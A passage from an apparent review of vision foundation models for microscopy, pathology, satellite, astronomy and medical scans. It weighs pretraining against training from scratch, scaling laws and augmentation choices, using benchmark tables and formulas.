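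After LoRA fine-tuning on only four labelled images, the F1 of UCell's smaller version on the MUSC images rose from 0.12 to 0.88, averaged over five runs with different images. The team did not adapt Cellpose-SAM in the same way, so that large model might have improved just as much.

UCell also differs from DASHA in its training data, about 7,600 microscope images pooled from four collections and containing 2.3 million outlined cells. Few laboratories have labels on that scale. The result shows that cell segmentation models do not need pretraining on photographs when the field shares its labelled images, but a laboratory with one small dataset still needs someone else's model as a starting point.

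### Images from another hospital

Xu and colleagues tested each network on images from the same dataset it trained on. A hospital that buys a segmentation program usually has different scanners and patients from the hospital where the developers trained it. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, tested networks in both situations, on polyps in colonoscopy images, tumours in breast ultrasound and skin lesions.

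The pretrained model was the smallest DINOv2, with 22 million parameters. It was adapted with LoRA at rank 32, which trained about 590,000 parameters, and a single added linear layer turned each patch embedding into a prediction. It was compared with two U-Nets of about 8 million parameters, one plain and one with shortcut connections between layers (a residual U-Net). Both were trained from scratch with the recipe of nnU-Net, a widely used system for configuring such networks.

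This training recipe makes the models trained from scratch reasonable baselines. On one external polyp set, the plain U-Net scored a Dice of 0.738, compared with the commonly cited 0.512. Comparing against the older figure would have shown a large advantage for pretraining, mostly because the baseline had been poorly trained.

The table gives the mean Dice for each group of test images. Two identical runs could differ by up to 0.013, so smaller gaps are not evidence of a real difference.

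| Test images | Training images | Plain U-Net | Residual U-Net | Adapted DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps, same sources | 1,305 | 0.880 | 0.872 | 0.878 |
| Polyps, other sources | 1,305 | 0.737 | 0.712 | 0.778 |
| Breast, same source | 479 | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.803 |
| Breast, other sources | 479 | 0.643 | 0.622 | 0.709 |
| Skin, other test sets | 2,075 | 0.888 | 0.882 | 0.907 |

On familiar images, the U-Nets did as well as DINOv2, but DINOv2 beat both U-Nets on all eight test sets of images from elsewhere. These eight results are not all independent. Kutlusan and Li found that every image in one polyp set also appears in another, and two of the skin sets come from the same archive as the training images. The breast result is the most convincing, because both external sets come from other institutions and the gap is at least five times the run-to-run variation.

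Despite its average score, DINOv2 at this setting found nothing in 13 polyp images, while the plain U-Net always found something. The missed polyps were mostly tiny, and DINOv2 divides a 224-pixel image into only 256 patches, so a polyp covering 1% of the image fills two or three of them. The U-Nets also traced fine edges better at that resolution, though DINOv2 traced them better on skin images at 392 pixels. DINOv2 still had fewer failures than the plain U-Net, counted as external images with a Dice below 0.1: 48 against 54 for polyps and 31 against 57 for breast tumours.

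Pretraining is the most likely cause of the advantage, but its effect cannot be separated from that of architecture. The study compared convolutional U-Nets with DINOv2, a transformer, and did not include a pretrained U-Net or the same transformer trained from scratch. The transformer design alone does not explain the lead, because frozen DINOv2 scored 0.614 on external polyps, well below the plain U-Net.

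UCell seems to contradict this result, because it performed about as well as a much larger pretrained model on new kinds of image. The variety of the training data may explain the difference. UCell was trained on four collections covering several types of microscope, while each U-Net was trained on images from one or two sources. A model may need varied training data to work well at a new hospital, and that variety can come from web photographs or from pooled labelled images. Testing this would require training a U-Net on images from many hospitals.

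### When labels are few

The most common argument for foundation models is that they need fewer labels. When Xu and colleagues cut the satellite training sets to a fifth, DASHA's average fell to 71.5, while DOFA-Large fell to 74.3 and CROMA-Large to 73.1. DOFA-Large's lead over DASHA grew from 1.0 to 2.8 points. Xu and colleagues describe supervised models as still competitive in this test. That is fair, but even a fifth of their smallest dataset is about 1,300 images, far more than many scientists have.

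*PANGAEA* (2024) compared twelve frozen foundation models, each with a trained decoder, against a U-Net and a vision transformer, both trained from scratch. The models had to outline objects, detect change or estimate forest biomass on eleven satellite datasets, using as little as a tenth of the labels. The table shows the number of datasets on which each model finished in the top two.

| Labels used | U-Net from scratch | CROMA |
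|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 2 |
| Half | 4 | 4 |
| A tenth | 2 | 6 |

The ranking flips depending on how many labels are available, as defenders of pretraining would predict. With all the labels, the U-Net won at mapping burn scars, floods and small farm fields. On farm fields it scored 46.3 mIoU, against 27.2 for the best foundation model. Freezing the pretrained weights probably explains much of that gap, since the vision transformer trained from scratch scored 38.4. Counts of top-two finishes are also crude, because a model can miss the top two by a tenth of a point.

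Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse or Relearn?*, removed the differences in architecture. They fine-tuned each satellite model twice, once from its pretrained weights and once from random ones, and expressed the benefit as

$$\text{gain}=\frac{s_{\text{pre}}-s_{\text{rand}}}{s_{\text{pre}}-s_{\text{chance}}}$$

where the three scores are those of the pretrained model, the model with random weights and guessing. A gain of 0 means that pretraining was useless, and a gain of 1 means that the model learned nothing without it. The gains were small on burn scars and floods, two of the tasks that the U-Net won in *PANGAEA*. They were largest on MADOS, a dataset of marine pollution with few labels, where CROMA had beaten the U-Net by 13 points. Two studies with different designs therefore agree about which tasks benefit.

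The pattern is less regular in medicine, where the number of labels predicts the benefit of pretraining within one kind of image but not across kinds. With 130 polyp images, Kutlusan and Li's residual U-Net trailed DINOv2 by 0.101 on familiar sources and 0.191 on unfamiliar ones. With 119 breast images, it was level on the familiar source and 0.104 behind on the others. For skin, the two models stayed about level even with a quarter of the training images. DINOv2 also missed small polyps more often when it had less data. With a tenth of the training set, it found nothing in 96 external polyp images, while the residual U-Net found nothing in one.

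Pathology may be the imaging field closest to repeating BERT's success, because a slide of billions of pixels often comes with a single label, which gives a network trained from scratch very little to learn from. UNI's large lead on lymph-node slides fits that expectation, but the encoders it beat were pretrained on photographs. Testing whether pretraining beats training from scratch would also require a strong network trained from scratch on the same slides.

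### One encoder for many tasks

Kutlusan and Li accept that for work within one hospital, the argument for a foundation model must be convenience, such as using one encoder for several tasks. The more fine-tuning changes the encoder, the less of it those tasks share.

Turkoglu and colleagues measured this directly. Any weight matrix has a set of directions along which it acts most strongly. If $U_{\text{pre}}$ and $U_{\text{ft}}$ hold the 32 strongest output directions before and after fine-tuning, and $V_{\text{pre}}$ and $V_{\text{ft}}$ the strongest input directions, their stability index is

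$$\mathrm{SSI}=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\|U_{\text{pre}}^{\top}U_{\text{ft}}\|_F^2}{32}+\frac{\|V_{\text{pre}}^{\top}V_{\text{ft}}\|_F^2}{32}\right]$$

An index of 1 means fine-tuning kept the same strong directions, and an index near 0 means it replaced them. Encoders trained on web images averaged 0.99 when fine-tuned on photographs. Satellite encoders fine-tuned on satellite tasks averaged about 0.54, so fine-tuning replaced much of what they learned in pretraining.

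The tasks differed, so the team also fine-tuned both kinds of encoder on the same satellite images, using only the colour channels. DINOv3 kept more of its structure than any satellite encoder and scored 9.6 mIoU points higher on MADOS and 7.0 higher on aerial land cover. Most of the satellite encoders can also use other spectral channels. With those channels, the best satellite encoder improved on MADOS from 50.6 to 65.2.

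Full fine-tuning can change an encoder's weights heavily even when the task doesn't need it. LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place, averaged 44.2 mIoU across five satellite encoders and three segmentation datasets, compared with 44.5 for full fine-tuning. On a crop-classification task that uses a series of images over time, LoRA fell 4.2 points behind. For many tasks, then, a laboratory can keep one encoder and store a small correction for each use. With Kutlusan and Li's models, twenty tasks would take about 34 million parameters, compared with 155 million for twenty plain U-Nets, and the shared encoder takes fewer parameters from the fourth task onward.

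LoRA saves storage and development work more than running time. Each task's LoRA correction changes the encoder's output, so the encoder has to process the image again for every task. Only a frozen encoder could process the image once for all tasks, and in the polyp study the frozen encoder was the version that performed worse than a U-Net trained from scratch.

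## Does more data, or a larger model, keep helping?

Claim (c), that encoders keep improving as data and networks grow, usually takes the form of a power law. If $n$ is the amount of training data, the error on a task is

$$\text{error}(n)=a\,n^{-b}+c$$

The floor $c$ is the error that remains however much data is added, for instance because some labels are wrong or the image does not contain the answer. The rest is reducible error, and $b$ sets how fast it falls. Halving the reducible error takes $2^{1/b}$ times as much data. With $b=0.1$ that is $2^{10}$, or about 1,000 times, so a team with 10,000 slides would need about ten million. With $b=0.3$ it is about 10 times, so the same team would need about 100,000.

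The formula has three unknowns, so measurements at three sizes do little to test it. A curve that looks flat may have a small $b$, or it may already be close to its floor.

"More data" can also mean several things. A pathology team can cut more tiles from the slides it has, scan more slides from the same patients, or add patients, organs, hospitals or stains. These don't grow in proportion to one another. *Training state-of-the-art pathology foundation models with orders of magnitude less data* (Karasikov, van Doorn and colleagues, 2025) used one collection of 80,000 slides from 10,141 patients, about eight each, and another of 25,000 slides from only 838 donors, about thirty each. The company Bioptimus reports that its encoder H-optimus-1 was trained on over a million slides from more than 800,000 patients. Network size can be varied separately from the data, and so can the length of training,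 because the same tile can be used many times.

### Early tests in pathology

*A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology* tested scaling by pretraining its model, UNI, on three nested collections of 1,404 slides (a million tiles), 21,444 slides (16 million) and 100,426 slides (100 million). It then evaluated each version on identifying the cancer in slides from 43 types, which divide into 108 finer diagnoses.

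On the 43 types, accuracy rose by 4.2 points from the smallest collection to the middle one and by 3.7 points from the middle to the largest. The first step multiplied the number of slides by fifteen and the second by less than five, so each doubling added about 1.1 points at first and 1.7 later. By this measure, UNI showed no sign of a plateau. With the same encoders and test slides, however, the share of slides with the right answer among the five best guesses flattened. It rose by 3.6 points and then by only 0.7, reaching 93.8%, where little was left to gain.

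The extra slides helped only with long enough training. After 50,000 steps, the encoder trained on 21,444 slides did better on the 43 types than the one trained on 100,426. By 125,000 steps, the encoder trained on more slides had kept improving, while the other had got worse.

The test cannot separate the effect of more slides from the effect of more tiles, because both increased together. The test slides came from Brigham and Women's Hospital, which also supplied pretraining slides, so the test does not measure gains on slides from unfamiliar sources.

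*A Clinical Benchmark of Public Self-Supervised Pathology Foundation Models* (Campanella, Chen and colleagues, 2024), published the next year, gave more reason to doubt that scale keeps helping. It compared encoders with 22 million to 1.1 billion parameters on twenty tasks, using slides from routine work at two New York hospital systems. For each task, a small network learned to combine the frozen tile embeddings into one prediction per slide.

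The 22-million-parameter encoder detected disease about as well as the 1.1-billion-parameter Prov-GigaPath, but every encoder scored an AUC above 0.9, even one pretrained on ImageNet, so a large model had little room to show an advantage. The small encoder was also trained on more slides than most of its rivals (423,563, against 171,189 for Prov-GigaPath and about 100,000 for UNI), though Virchow had more still. Its slides came from the same hospital system and make of scanner as those in all the detection tasks, although no slide appeared in both sets. The comparison therefore shows that a small network can do well on tasks of this kind after training on a great many slides, but it cannot show that the number of slides is unimportant.

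Larger encoders tended to be better at predicting biomarkers, molecular properties such as a gene mutation that a pathologist can't normally see on a slide. The advantage was clearest for mutations in lung cancer and absent for several markers in breast cancer. Campanella and colleagues suspect that the choice of training slides explains this better than size does. Prov-GigaPath was trained on about 77,000 lung slides, UNI on about 10,000, and the small encoder on around 1,000. Virchow, with 631 million parameters and nearly 1.5 million slides in all, trailed both UNI and Prov-GigaPath on the lung mutations. Using more computing power to train an encoder didn't reliably make it better either. UNI took about 1,000 GPU-hours to train and the small encoder about 2,500, after adjusting for its smaller GPUs, yet UNI was better on average at biomarkers.

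### Twelve thousand slides against three million

Karasikov and colleagues went further. They took a 1.1-billion-parameter network that already had DINOv2's weights from web images and continued its training on 12,000 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive covering 32 types of cancer from many hospitals. The resulting model, Midnight-12k, averaged 0.763 over thirteen scores covering tile classification, slide classification, segmentation and the prediction of gene activity. Virchow2 averaged 0.766 after training on 3.1 million slides, 258 times as many. The uncertainty on each average is about 0.005, so the two models are level.

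The starting network, with only its web-trained weights, averaged 0.674. UNI-2, trained on 350,000 slides, reached 0.776. So the first 12,000 slides were enough for almost nine-tenths of UNI-2's improvement over the starting network.

The same network did far worse when trained on only a tenth of the 12,000 TCGA slides, scoring 0.90 instead of 0.93 on PatchCamelyon, a test of whether a small tile contains tumour. Going beyond 12,000 slides helped little, with 80,000 more from the Netherlands Cancer Institute raising the average score from 0.763 to 0.767. Extra tiles from the same slides also helped little. Midnight-12k trained on about 384 million tiles, each cut from a random position, and a version limited to 100 million fixed tiles averaged 0.757.

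Changing one part of the training recipe had a much larger effect than any of this. DINOv2 includes a term that pushes the embeddings in a batch apart, and the original version of that term becomes unstable when many images look alike, as tissue tiles do. In a test with an 86-million-parameter network, replacing the term raised the average score on the main benchmark from 0.704 to 0.754. Adding 80,000 slides to the same network's training data raised it by 0.006.

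Karasikov and colleagues write that pathology "remains far from saturation", meaning that today's algorithms extract only a fraction of what the large archives contain, and that better ones would benefit from the extra slides. This is a reasonable inference, but the results are equally consistent with the large archives holding little more of what these benchmarks measure. Under a power law, even with an exponent of 0.1, multiplying the data by 258 should remove 43% of the reducible error. Virchow2 shows no such gain over Midnight-12k, but the two models differ in recipe as well as data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of data.

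If tiles from one slide add little, it may be better to use more slides and take fewer tiles from each. *Diversity Over Scale* (2025) introduced Athena, an encoder trained on 115 million tiles, several times fewer than its recent competitors, with only a moderate number from each slide. This approach should work because two tiles from one slide share a patient, a stain and a scanner, so the second repeats much of the first. Midnight's experiment with fixed tiles is consistent with this.

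Two broad benchmarks have examined which kind of growth matters. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* correlated encoders' scores with the size and variety of their pretraining sets. All the correlations were positive, but only those with the number of patients (0.73) and the number of tissue sites (0.74) were statistically significant, both on tasks about the appearance of tissue. The correlation with the number of slides was not significant. The encoders also differ in recipe, so these correlations are suggestive at best.

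*Evaluating Vision and Pathology Foundation Models for Computational Pathology* found that encoders trained on fewer than 100,000 slides did worse on average than those trained on more. Encoders with over 300 million parameters did better than smaller ones on tasks built from TCGA, but had no significant advantage on other collections. One possible reason is that many encoders were also trained on TCGA, and a larger network may memorize more of it. UNI's developers had recognized the risk of testing an encoder on the collection it was trained on. REMEDIS, an earlier encoder pretrained on TCGA, classified kidney cancers with 97.3% accuracy on TCGA slides and 79.0% on slides from elsewhere. UNI, which was not pretrained on TCGA, scored 94.7% on TCGA slides and 96.3% on the others.

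### The leading pathology encoders of 2026

By late 2026, million-slide collections had become normal. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) tests four encoders that fairly represent the field: Virchow2, H-optimus-1, UNI-2 and Prov-GigaPath, each with between 632 million and 1.1 billion parameters. In September, *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026) added another encoder with 1.1 billion parameters, which Caris Life Sciences, a cancer-testing company, trained on about 575,000 slides. Li and colleagues write that more slides and larger encoders now bring diminishing returns on standard tile benchmarks.

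Their results look quite different on PathoROB, which measures whether an encoder groups tissue by biology or by hospital. Its robustness index is the fraction of a tile's nearest neighbours that show the same kind of tissue but come from a different hospital. The table lists this index beside the thirteen-score average from Karasikov and colleagues for encoders that appear in either comparison.

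| Encoder | Pretraining slides | Average of 13 scores | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 0.763 | – |
| Phikon-v2 | 60,000 | 0.718 | 0.469 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 0.749 | 0.598 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.752 | 0.630 |
| UNI-2 | 350,000 | 0.776 | 0.757 |
| HERO | 575,000 | – | 0.892 |
| H-optimus-1 | over 1 million | – | 0.814 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.766 | 0.861 |

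From UNI to Virchow2, the average score hardly changes, while the robustness index rises from 0.598 to 0.861. On one of the three datasets behind the index, of breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes, scores range from 0.019 for Phikon-v2 to 0.806 for Virchow2. Excluding HERO, robustness rises with the number of slides in every row, though the gains shrink at the largest slide counts. Going from 60,000 slides to 350,000 added 0.29, and going from 350,000 to 3.1 million added 0.10.

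HERO breaks that pattern, with the best index and fewer slides than either H-optimus-1 or Virchow2. Li and colleagues credit the selection of tiles among other things. Their archive yielded 1.1 billion tiles, and some organs were heavily over-represented. The female genital tract accounted for 7% of the slides but 27% of the tiles, because the sections are large. The team sorted the tiles into 10,000 clusters by appearance, using a frozen DINOv2 encoder, and took from each cluster at most a fixed number $L$,

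$$q_c=\min(n_c,L)$$

where $n_c$ is the number of tiles in cluster $c$. They chose $L$ so that the total came to 500 million. Rare patterns stayed in full and common ones lost their surplus. This is the same idea that Meta used to select web photographs for DINOv3.

The comparison cannot show that the selection caused the result, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because HERO's archive, network and training also differ from the others'. They ran HERO themselves but took the other models' scores from a public leaderboard. Scores also do not rise consistently with the number of slides on a second robustness test, PLISM, which checks whether an encoder still recognises a piece of tissue after a laboratory has rescanned or restained it. UNI and UNI-2 scored almost the same (0.325 and 0.332) despite a 3.5-fold difference in slides, and Virchow2 (0.464) scored slightly below H-Optimus-0 (0.480),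 which had a sixth as many.

*Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) reports that encoders trained on over 100 million tiles were no better at judging whether tissue images from different sources are alike than encoders trained on far fewer. The paper treats this as evidence against scale and suggests that the training objective may be the problem. The result seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but they measure scale in slides rather than tiles. If robustness comes from training on images from many laboratories, the number of tiles is the wrong measure. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also use different tests.

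Two groups showed in 2026 that a small network can retain most of what a very large one has learned. Kaspar, Ignatov and Boeva (2026), in *DistillPath*, used 6,000 public slides to train a 22-million-parameter encoder to imitate Virchow2. Its average score on seven tasks was within 0.015 of Virchow2's, with 29 times fewer parameters. Usuyama, Valanarasu and colleagues (2026), in *GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash*, did the same with the billion-parameter Prov-GigaPath as the teacher. Their small model, which also has a compact network for combining tiles, averaged 0.826 on two slide-level tasks, against 0.853 for the original, and needed a fiftieth of the computation per slide. This result comes from one run on two tasks, but it is consistent with DistillPath's.

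The large networks are still useful, because the small ones needed one as a teacher. Kaiko-S, a 22-million-parameter encoder trained without Prov-GigaPath as a teacher, averaged 0.738 in the comparison by Usuyama and colleagues, although it also lacked the pretrained network that combines tiles. Size may matter more for learning from unlabelled slides than for storing what was learned. Either way, the small encoder is the better practical choice for a hospital that only wants to use one.

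Even within pathology, model size and the amount of training data poorly predict which encoder is better. *DaX* (2026), which trained a matched pair of ViT-B and ViT-L encoders, found that large-scale pretraining helps overall, but models with similar amounts of data or similar numbers of parameters still differ notably in performance.

### Galaxies and cells

Astronomy provides a cleaner experiment. For *Scaling Laws for Galaxy Images*, Walmsley, Bowles and colleagues (2024) gathered about 840,000 images from five telescopes, with more than 100 million answers from Galaxy Zoo volunteers. The networks learned 88 tasks at once, such as counting a galaxy's spiral arms or deciding whether it has a bar across its centre. The volunteers' answers served as labels, so the training was supervised and the result applies to self-supervision only by analogy.

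Walmsley and colleagues found that more labelled images helped on every task and for all five families of network, and that the exponent of the power law was similar across the families. More parameters helped only on some tasks. Larger networks counted spiral arms better but were no better at spotting bars. They gained little with 123,000 training images, but with 492,000, performance kept improving with size up to about 100 million parameters.

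Their data range is narrow, spanning only a factor of four, from 123,000 to 492,000 images. Over that range, an exponent of 0.1 would remove 13% of the reducible error and an exponent of 0.3 would remove 34%. Below it, performance fell faster than the power law predicts. They could not test larger datasets because they had used all the existing human labels. A self-supervised encoder would not have that limit.

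Better performance on the 88 training tasks carried over only partly to new ones. Training on galaxies after ImageNet cut the error on five new tasks by an average of 31% compared with ImageNet alone. Enlarging the network or the galaxy collection brought modest further gains. Walmsley and colleagues advise astronomers to collect a varied set of around a million galaxy images before using the largest ImageNet model.

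The drug-discovery company Recursion has scaled up masked autoencoders trained on microscopy images of cells after researchers have switched off a gene or added a compound. *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues, 2025) uses two of these encoders, a ViT-L and a larger ViT-G, which both read six-channel images in patches of 8 by 8 pixels. A linear classifier on the ViT-G's embeddings identified the cell type correctly 97% of the time among 23 types, the functional group of the disabled gene 32% of the time among 39, and the experimental batch 88% of the time among 272. These scores cover only the ViT-G, so they don't show whether its extra parameters helped. The batch information is unwanted, and its presence shows that a large microscopy encoder can record laboratory conditions along with the biology, so a rising score needs checking before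 it counts as support for claim (c).

### Scans of the head and body

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography*, pretrained one network on 10%, 30% and 100% of 361,663 head CT scans from NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. They did this separately with self-distillation and with a masked autoencoder, then fine-tuned on diagnoses such as bleeding, tumours and dementia. More scans gave better results with both methods, and self-distillation made better use of them.

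On CQ500, a small collection from India, the curve was flat between 10% and 30% and then jumped at 100%. Zhu and colleagues read this as a sign that scale matters most for small datasets. The evidence for that claim is weak because the evaluation used only 236 scans across ten tasks, and few of the scans were positive for the rarer kinds of bleeding. Chance could produce both the flat stretch and the jump.

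Two brain-imaging studies varied network size as well as the amount of data. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reported a 1.3% gain in AUC from more pretraining data, and a gain of 1.5% to 1.9% from increasing the number of parameters from 121 million to 429 million. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) used scans of brain activity over time to train networks of several sizes on several amounts of data. Extra data helped large networks more than small ones, and extra parameters helped more when there was more data. The galaxy networks showed the same pattern. A group that increases only the data or only the network size may therefore see performance level off and wrongly blame the field's images.

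The most detailed use of the power law comes from Lee, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging*. They pretrained masked autoencoders on six kinds of 3D scan and fitted a separate curve for each kind $i$,

$$L_i(T)=E_i+\frac{C_i}{T^{\beta_i}}$$

where $L_i$ is the error in rebuilding hidden parts of the scan, $E_i$ is the floor and $T$ is the number of scans drawn during training. The exponent ranged from 0.21 for one type of brain MRI (T1) to 0.76 for PET scans of the head and neck. By the arithmetic above, halving the reducible error takes about 27 times the training for the brain MRI and 2.5 times for the PET scans. A single scaling law for "medical images" would be wrong for both.

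Training on one kind of scan also helps with others. Lee and colleagues describe this with a coefficient $\tau_{ij}$, the value of one scan of kind $j$ to a network that will work on kind $i$, measured in scans of kind $i$. If a share $h_j$ of the training goes to kind $j$, the predicted error becomes

$$\hat L_i=E_i+\frac{C_i}{\left(\sum_j \tau_{ij}h_jT\right)^{\beta_i}}$$

Abdominal CT is a "hub": training on it helps with several other kinds of scan. Head-and-neck PET is an "island" that needs its own data, because one abdominal CT scan is worth only 0.04 of a PET scan for learning it. With 100,000 draws, the formula allocates 56% to PET, 24% to abdominal CT and the minimum of 5% to each of the rest. Brain T1 scans therefore get 5,000 draws, but training on the other kinds makes these worth about 20,000.

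This mixture beat the ordinary one, which followed the number of scans available. The headline figure of 58% is how much higher the ordinary mixture's error was at 50,000 draws, so the new mixture's error was 37% lower. At 200,000 draws, the ordinary mixture's error was only 4% higher. Lee and colleagues suggest that by then the network was nearing its lowest achievable error or was too small to learn more. The formula, fitted on runs of up to 100,000 draws, predicted an average error of 0.0227 at 200,000, close to the measured 0.0224.

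The better mixture also helped with real tasks. On a brain PET classification task, a network trained from scratch was 75.4% accurate. Pretraining on the ordinary mixture lowered accuracy to 69.7%, while pretraining on the better mixture raised it to 78.1%. However, the law predicts how well a network rebuilds scans, which is only a stand-in for diagnosis. Also, $T$ counts draws, which can repeat the same scan, so the curves describe the effect of longer training more directly than the effect of more patients.

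### Reading a flat curve

Some curves are flat because the test leaves little room for improvement. In the comparison of thirteen scores, a web-image encoder reached 0.943 at classifying colorectal tissue and the best tissue encoder reached 0.970, so even a very large archive could show only a small gain. Usuyama and colleagues ran the same nine models on two tasks. Scores ranged from 0.928 to 0.965 for grading prostate cancer, and from 0.525 to 0.757 for naming 30 types of brain tumour. The two tasks use different measures, but an average that mixes them will hide much of the difference between the models. PathoROB shows that tile benchmarks can also hide differences, because encoders with similar scores on them vary widely in how strongly they group tissue by hospital.

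Lack of variety in the data explains others. Midnight gained little from extra tiles cut from slides already in its training set, and its average score fell slightly when the team added 25,000 slides from 838 donors to TCGA. In Campanella and colleagues' benchmark, encoders trained on many lung slides were better at predicting lung mutations. For pathology, lack of variety is probably the best-supported explanation of why the number of slides is such a weak guide to performance, although nobody has yet varied patients, hospitals and slides one at a time with everything else fixed.

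A few results look like a real limit, though perhaps of the training method rather than the images. Campanella and colleagues tested how well every encoder could predict which lung cancer patients would respond to immunotherapy. All did little better than chance, and the best, UNI, had an AUC of 0.6. Earlier work based on how neighbouring cells are arranged on the slide had reached about 0.7. The slides therefore contain some predictive information that encoders trained on 100 million to 2 billion tiles failed to capture.

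Telling these cases apart requires an experiment that changes one thing at a time. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) comes close, varying the number of images while holding the network and computing budget fixed. Pathology has enough slides for a similar test at a far larger scale, but most are in private archives, and the leading encoders differ in training recipe as well as in the slides used.

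## Must the augmentations and the training objective be redesigned?

When Karasikov and colleagues replaced one term in DINOv2's training objective, a small tissue network improved more than it did from 80,000 extra slides. A recipe copied from work on photographs can therefore limit progress in a field even when images are plentiful, which counts against claim (d), that no field-specific design is needed. Most of the dispute over this claim concerns augmentations. In methods that train an encoder to match two views of an image, the augmentations determine what the encoder ignores.

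### What two views agree on

Suppose that two independent numbers describe every tissue tile. One is the strength of the stain, which varies between tiles with a variance of 9, and the other is the shape of the cells, which varies with a variance of 1. Each view of a tile adds its own random noise, of variance 1, to both numbers. The agreement between two views of the same tile is the correlation

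$$\text{agreement}=\frac{\text{variance between tiles}}{\text{variance between tiles}+\text{noise variance}}$$

which is 9/10 = 0.9 for stain and 1/2 = 0.5 for shape.

Now train an encoder to describe each tile with a single number that agrees as closely as possible across views. If the encoder gives stain a weight $a$ and shape a weight $b$, the agreement is

$$\frac{9a^2+b^2}{10a^2+2b^2}$$

This reaches its maximum of 0.9 only when $b=0$, so the encoder keeps stain and discards shape. A billion more tiles of the same kind would not change that, because they would only make the estimates of the same two agreements more exact. The encoder would keep shape if the tiles came from so many organs and diseases that shape varied more than stain.

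An augmentation can also change which feature the encoder keeps. If the program draws a new stain value for every view, as if a different laboratory had stained each one, two views agree on stain no better than chance. Their agreement on shape is still 0.5, so the encoder keeps shape. If the program instead adds random stain changes of variance $v$, the agreement on stain is $9/(10+v)$, which falls below 0.5 only when $v$ exceeds 8. The program therefore has to vary the stain almost as much as it already varies between tiles.

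With two numbers in the embedding, and an objective that stops them from duplicating each other, the encoder can keep both stain and shape. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the example does not prove that a large encoder loses anything, only that more images of the same kind cannot correct an objective that favours the wrong feature when space is short. However, two crops of a real tile also share many other properties, such as the scanner's sharpness, which compete for space. Even when an embedding contains shape, stain may dominate the distances between embeddings, which would mislead a nearest-neighbour classifier more than a linear one.

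### Colour in tissue slides

Stain augmentation mimics variation in staining by measuring how colours vary across the training slides, drawing a plausible average and spread for each colour, and recolouring each tile to match. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised Learning on Diverse Pathology Datasets* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2022) tested it with an encoder pretrained using Barlow Twins on tiles from TCGA, the public cancer archive. Barlow Twins makes each number in the embedding agree across views of the same tile while keeping the numbers uncorrelated with one another. The paper evaluated the encoder on outlining and classifying cell nuclei in a dataset of only 41 images, with scores from 0 to 100.

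| Augmentations during pretraining | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard settings for photographs, with strong colour jitter, greyscale and solarisation | 50.71 |
| The same, plus vertical flips and minus solarisation | 51.07 |
| Stain augmentation and vertical flips | 50.71 |
| Stain augmentation, vertical flips and greyscale | 50.99 |
| Stain augmentation, vertical flips, greyscale and weak colour jitter | 51.61 |
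| Stain augmentation, vertical flips, greyscale and strong colour jitter | 50.51 |

Colour jitter randomly changes brightness, contrast and colour, and solarisation inverts the brightest pixels. Kang and colleagues concluded that the standard augmentations are suboptimal for tissue and that strong jitter does substantial harm, but in the table strong jitter hurt only when added to stain augmentation. Strong jitter without stain augmentation scored slightly higher than stain augmentation alone. These scores span about one point, which is small for a test on so few images. Magnification mattered more, with a score of 48.83 after pretraining on tiles at only the higher of two magnifications and 51.61 with both.

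Greyscale augmentation helped even though no pathologist looks at grey versions of these slides. The toy example suggests this is because an augmentation can work by removing the agreement on colour, whether or not the result looks realistic.

In *Domain-specific optimization and diverse evaluation of self-supervised models for histopathology*, Lai, Ahmed and colleagues at Google (2023) tested changes to the augmentations and training objective. They pretrained on 60 million tiles and scored each model by its average AUC over eleven tasks. They then removed the changes one at a time from their two best recipes. Only removing stain augmentation lowered the test score in both, by 0.28 and 0.14 points, but each score was uncertain by about half a point. Simulated sensor noise and a combined training objective had helped during development but gave no clear gain on the test images.

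Spotting dividing cells was not one of the tasks used for tuning. On this task, the tuned version of SimCLR scored 79.3 and the untuned version 87.8. Adding the embeddings of the central patches, where the cell in question lies, raised the scores to 95.2 and 96.6, respectively. For this task, the choice of embeddings mattered more than the choice between the two training recipes.

In Karasikov and colleagues' tests, stain augmentation raised the score for predicting gene activity from 0.367 to 0.376 and left the main benchmark unchanged. They kept it anyway to make the encoder less sensitive to staining. Together, the three studies show a small benefit on ordinary benchmarks, which may understate the benefit at a laboratory whose slides look different.

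Pathology models differ in how far they adapt their augmentations to tissue. *Towards Cellular-Scale Interpretability in Pathology Foundation Models for Biomarker Assessment* (2025) describes an encoder trained with random stain changes on about 84 million tiles. *StainNet* (2025) keeps the settings used for photographs, including strong colour jitter and no vertical flips, although tissue tiles have no natural orientation. According to *Augmentation Strategy for DINO in Glaucoma Classification* (2026), most self-supervised work on medical images copies its augmentations from photographs. Idris, Mohammed and Fanijo (2025), in *Stronger is not better*, found that copying them does not always help when the task is to outline structures in medical images.

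### Choosing augmentations from the physics

Kazimi and Sandfeld (2026), in *Physics-Aligned Self-Supervised Learning for Scientific Imaging*, propose a procedure for choosing augmentations. A scientist writes down how the instrument turns a sample into an image, lists candidate augmentations and sorts them. A candidate is a symmetry if altering the sample and then imaging it gives the same result as imaging the sample and then altering the image. Other candidates imitate variation in the instrument, such as noise or a change in detector gain. The scientist keeps these two groups,

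$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{phys}}=\mathcal{T}_{\text{sym}}\cup\mathcal{T}_{\text{acq}}$$

and drops everything else. Short pretraining runs then check the embeddings for signs of collapse, and further runs add or remove one augmentation at a time.

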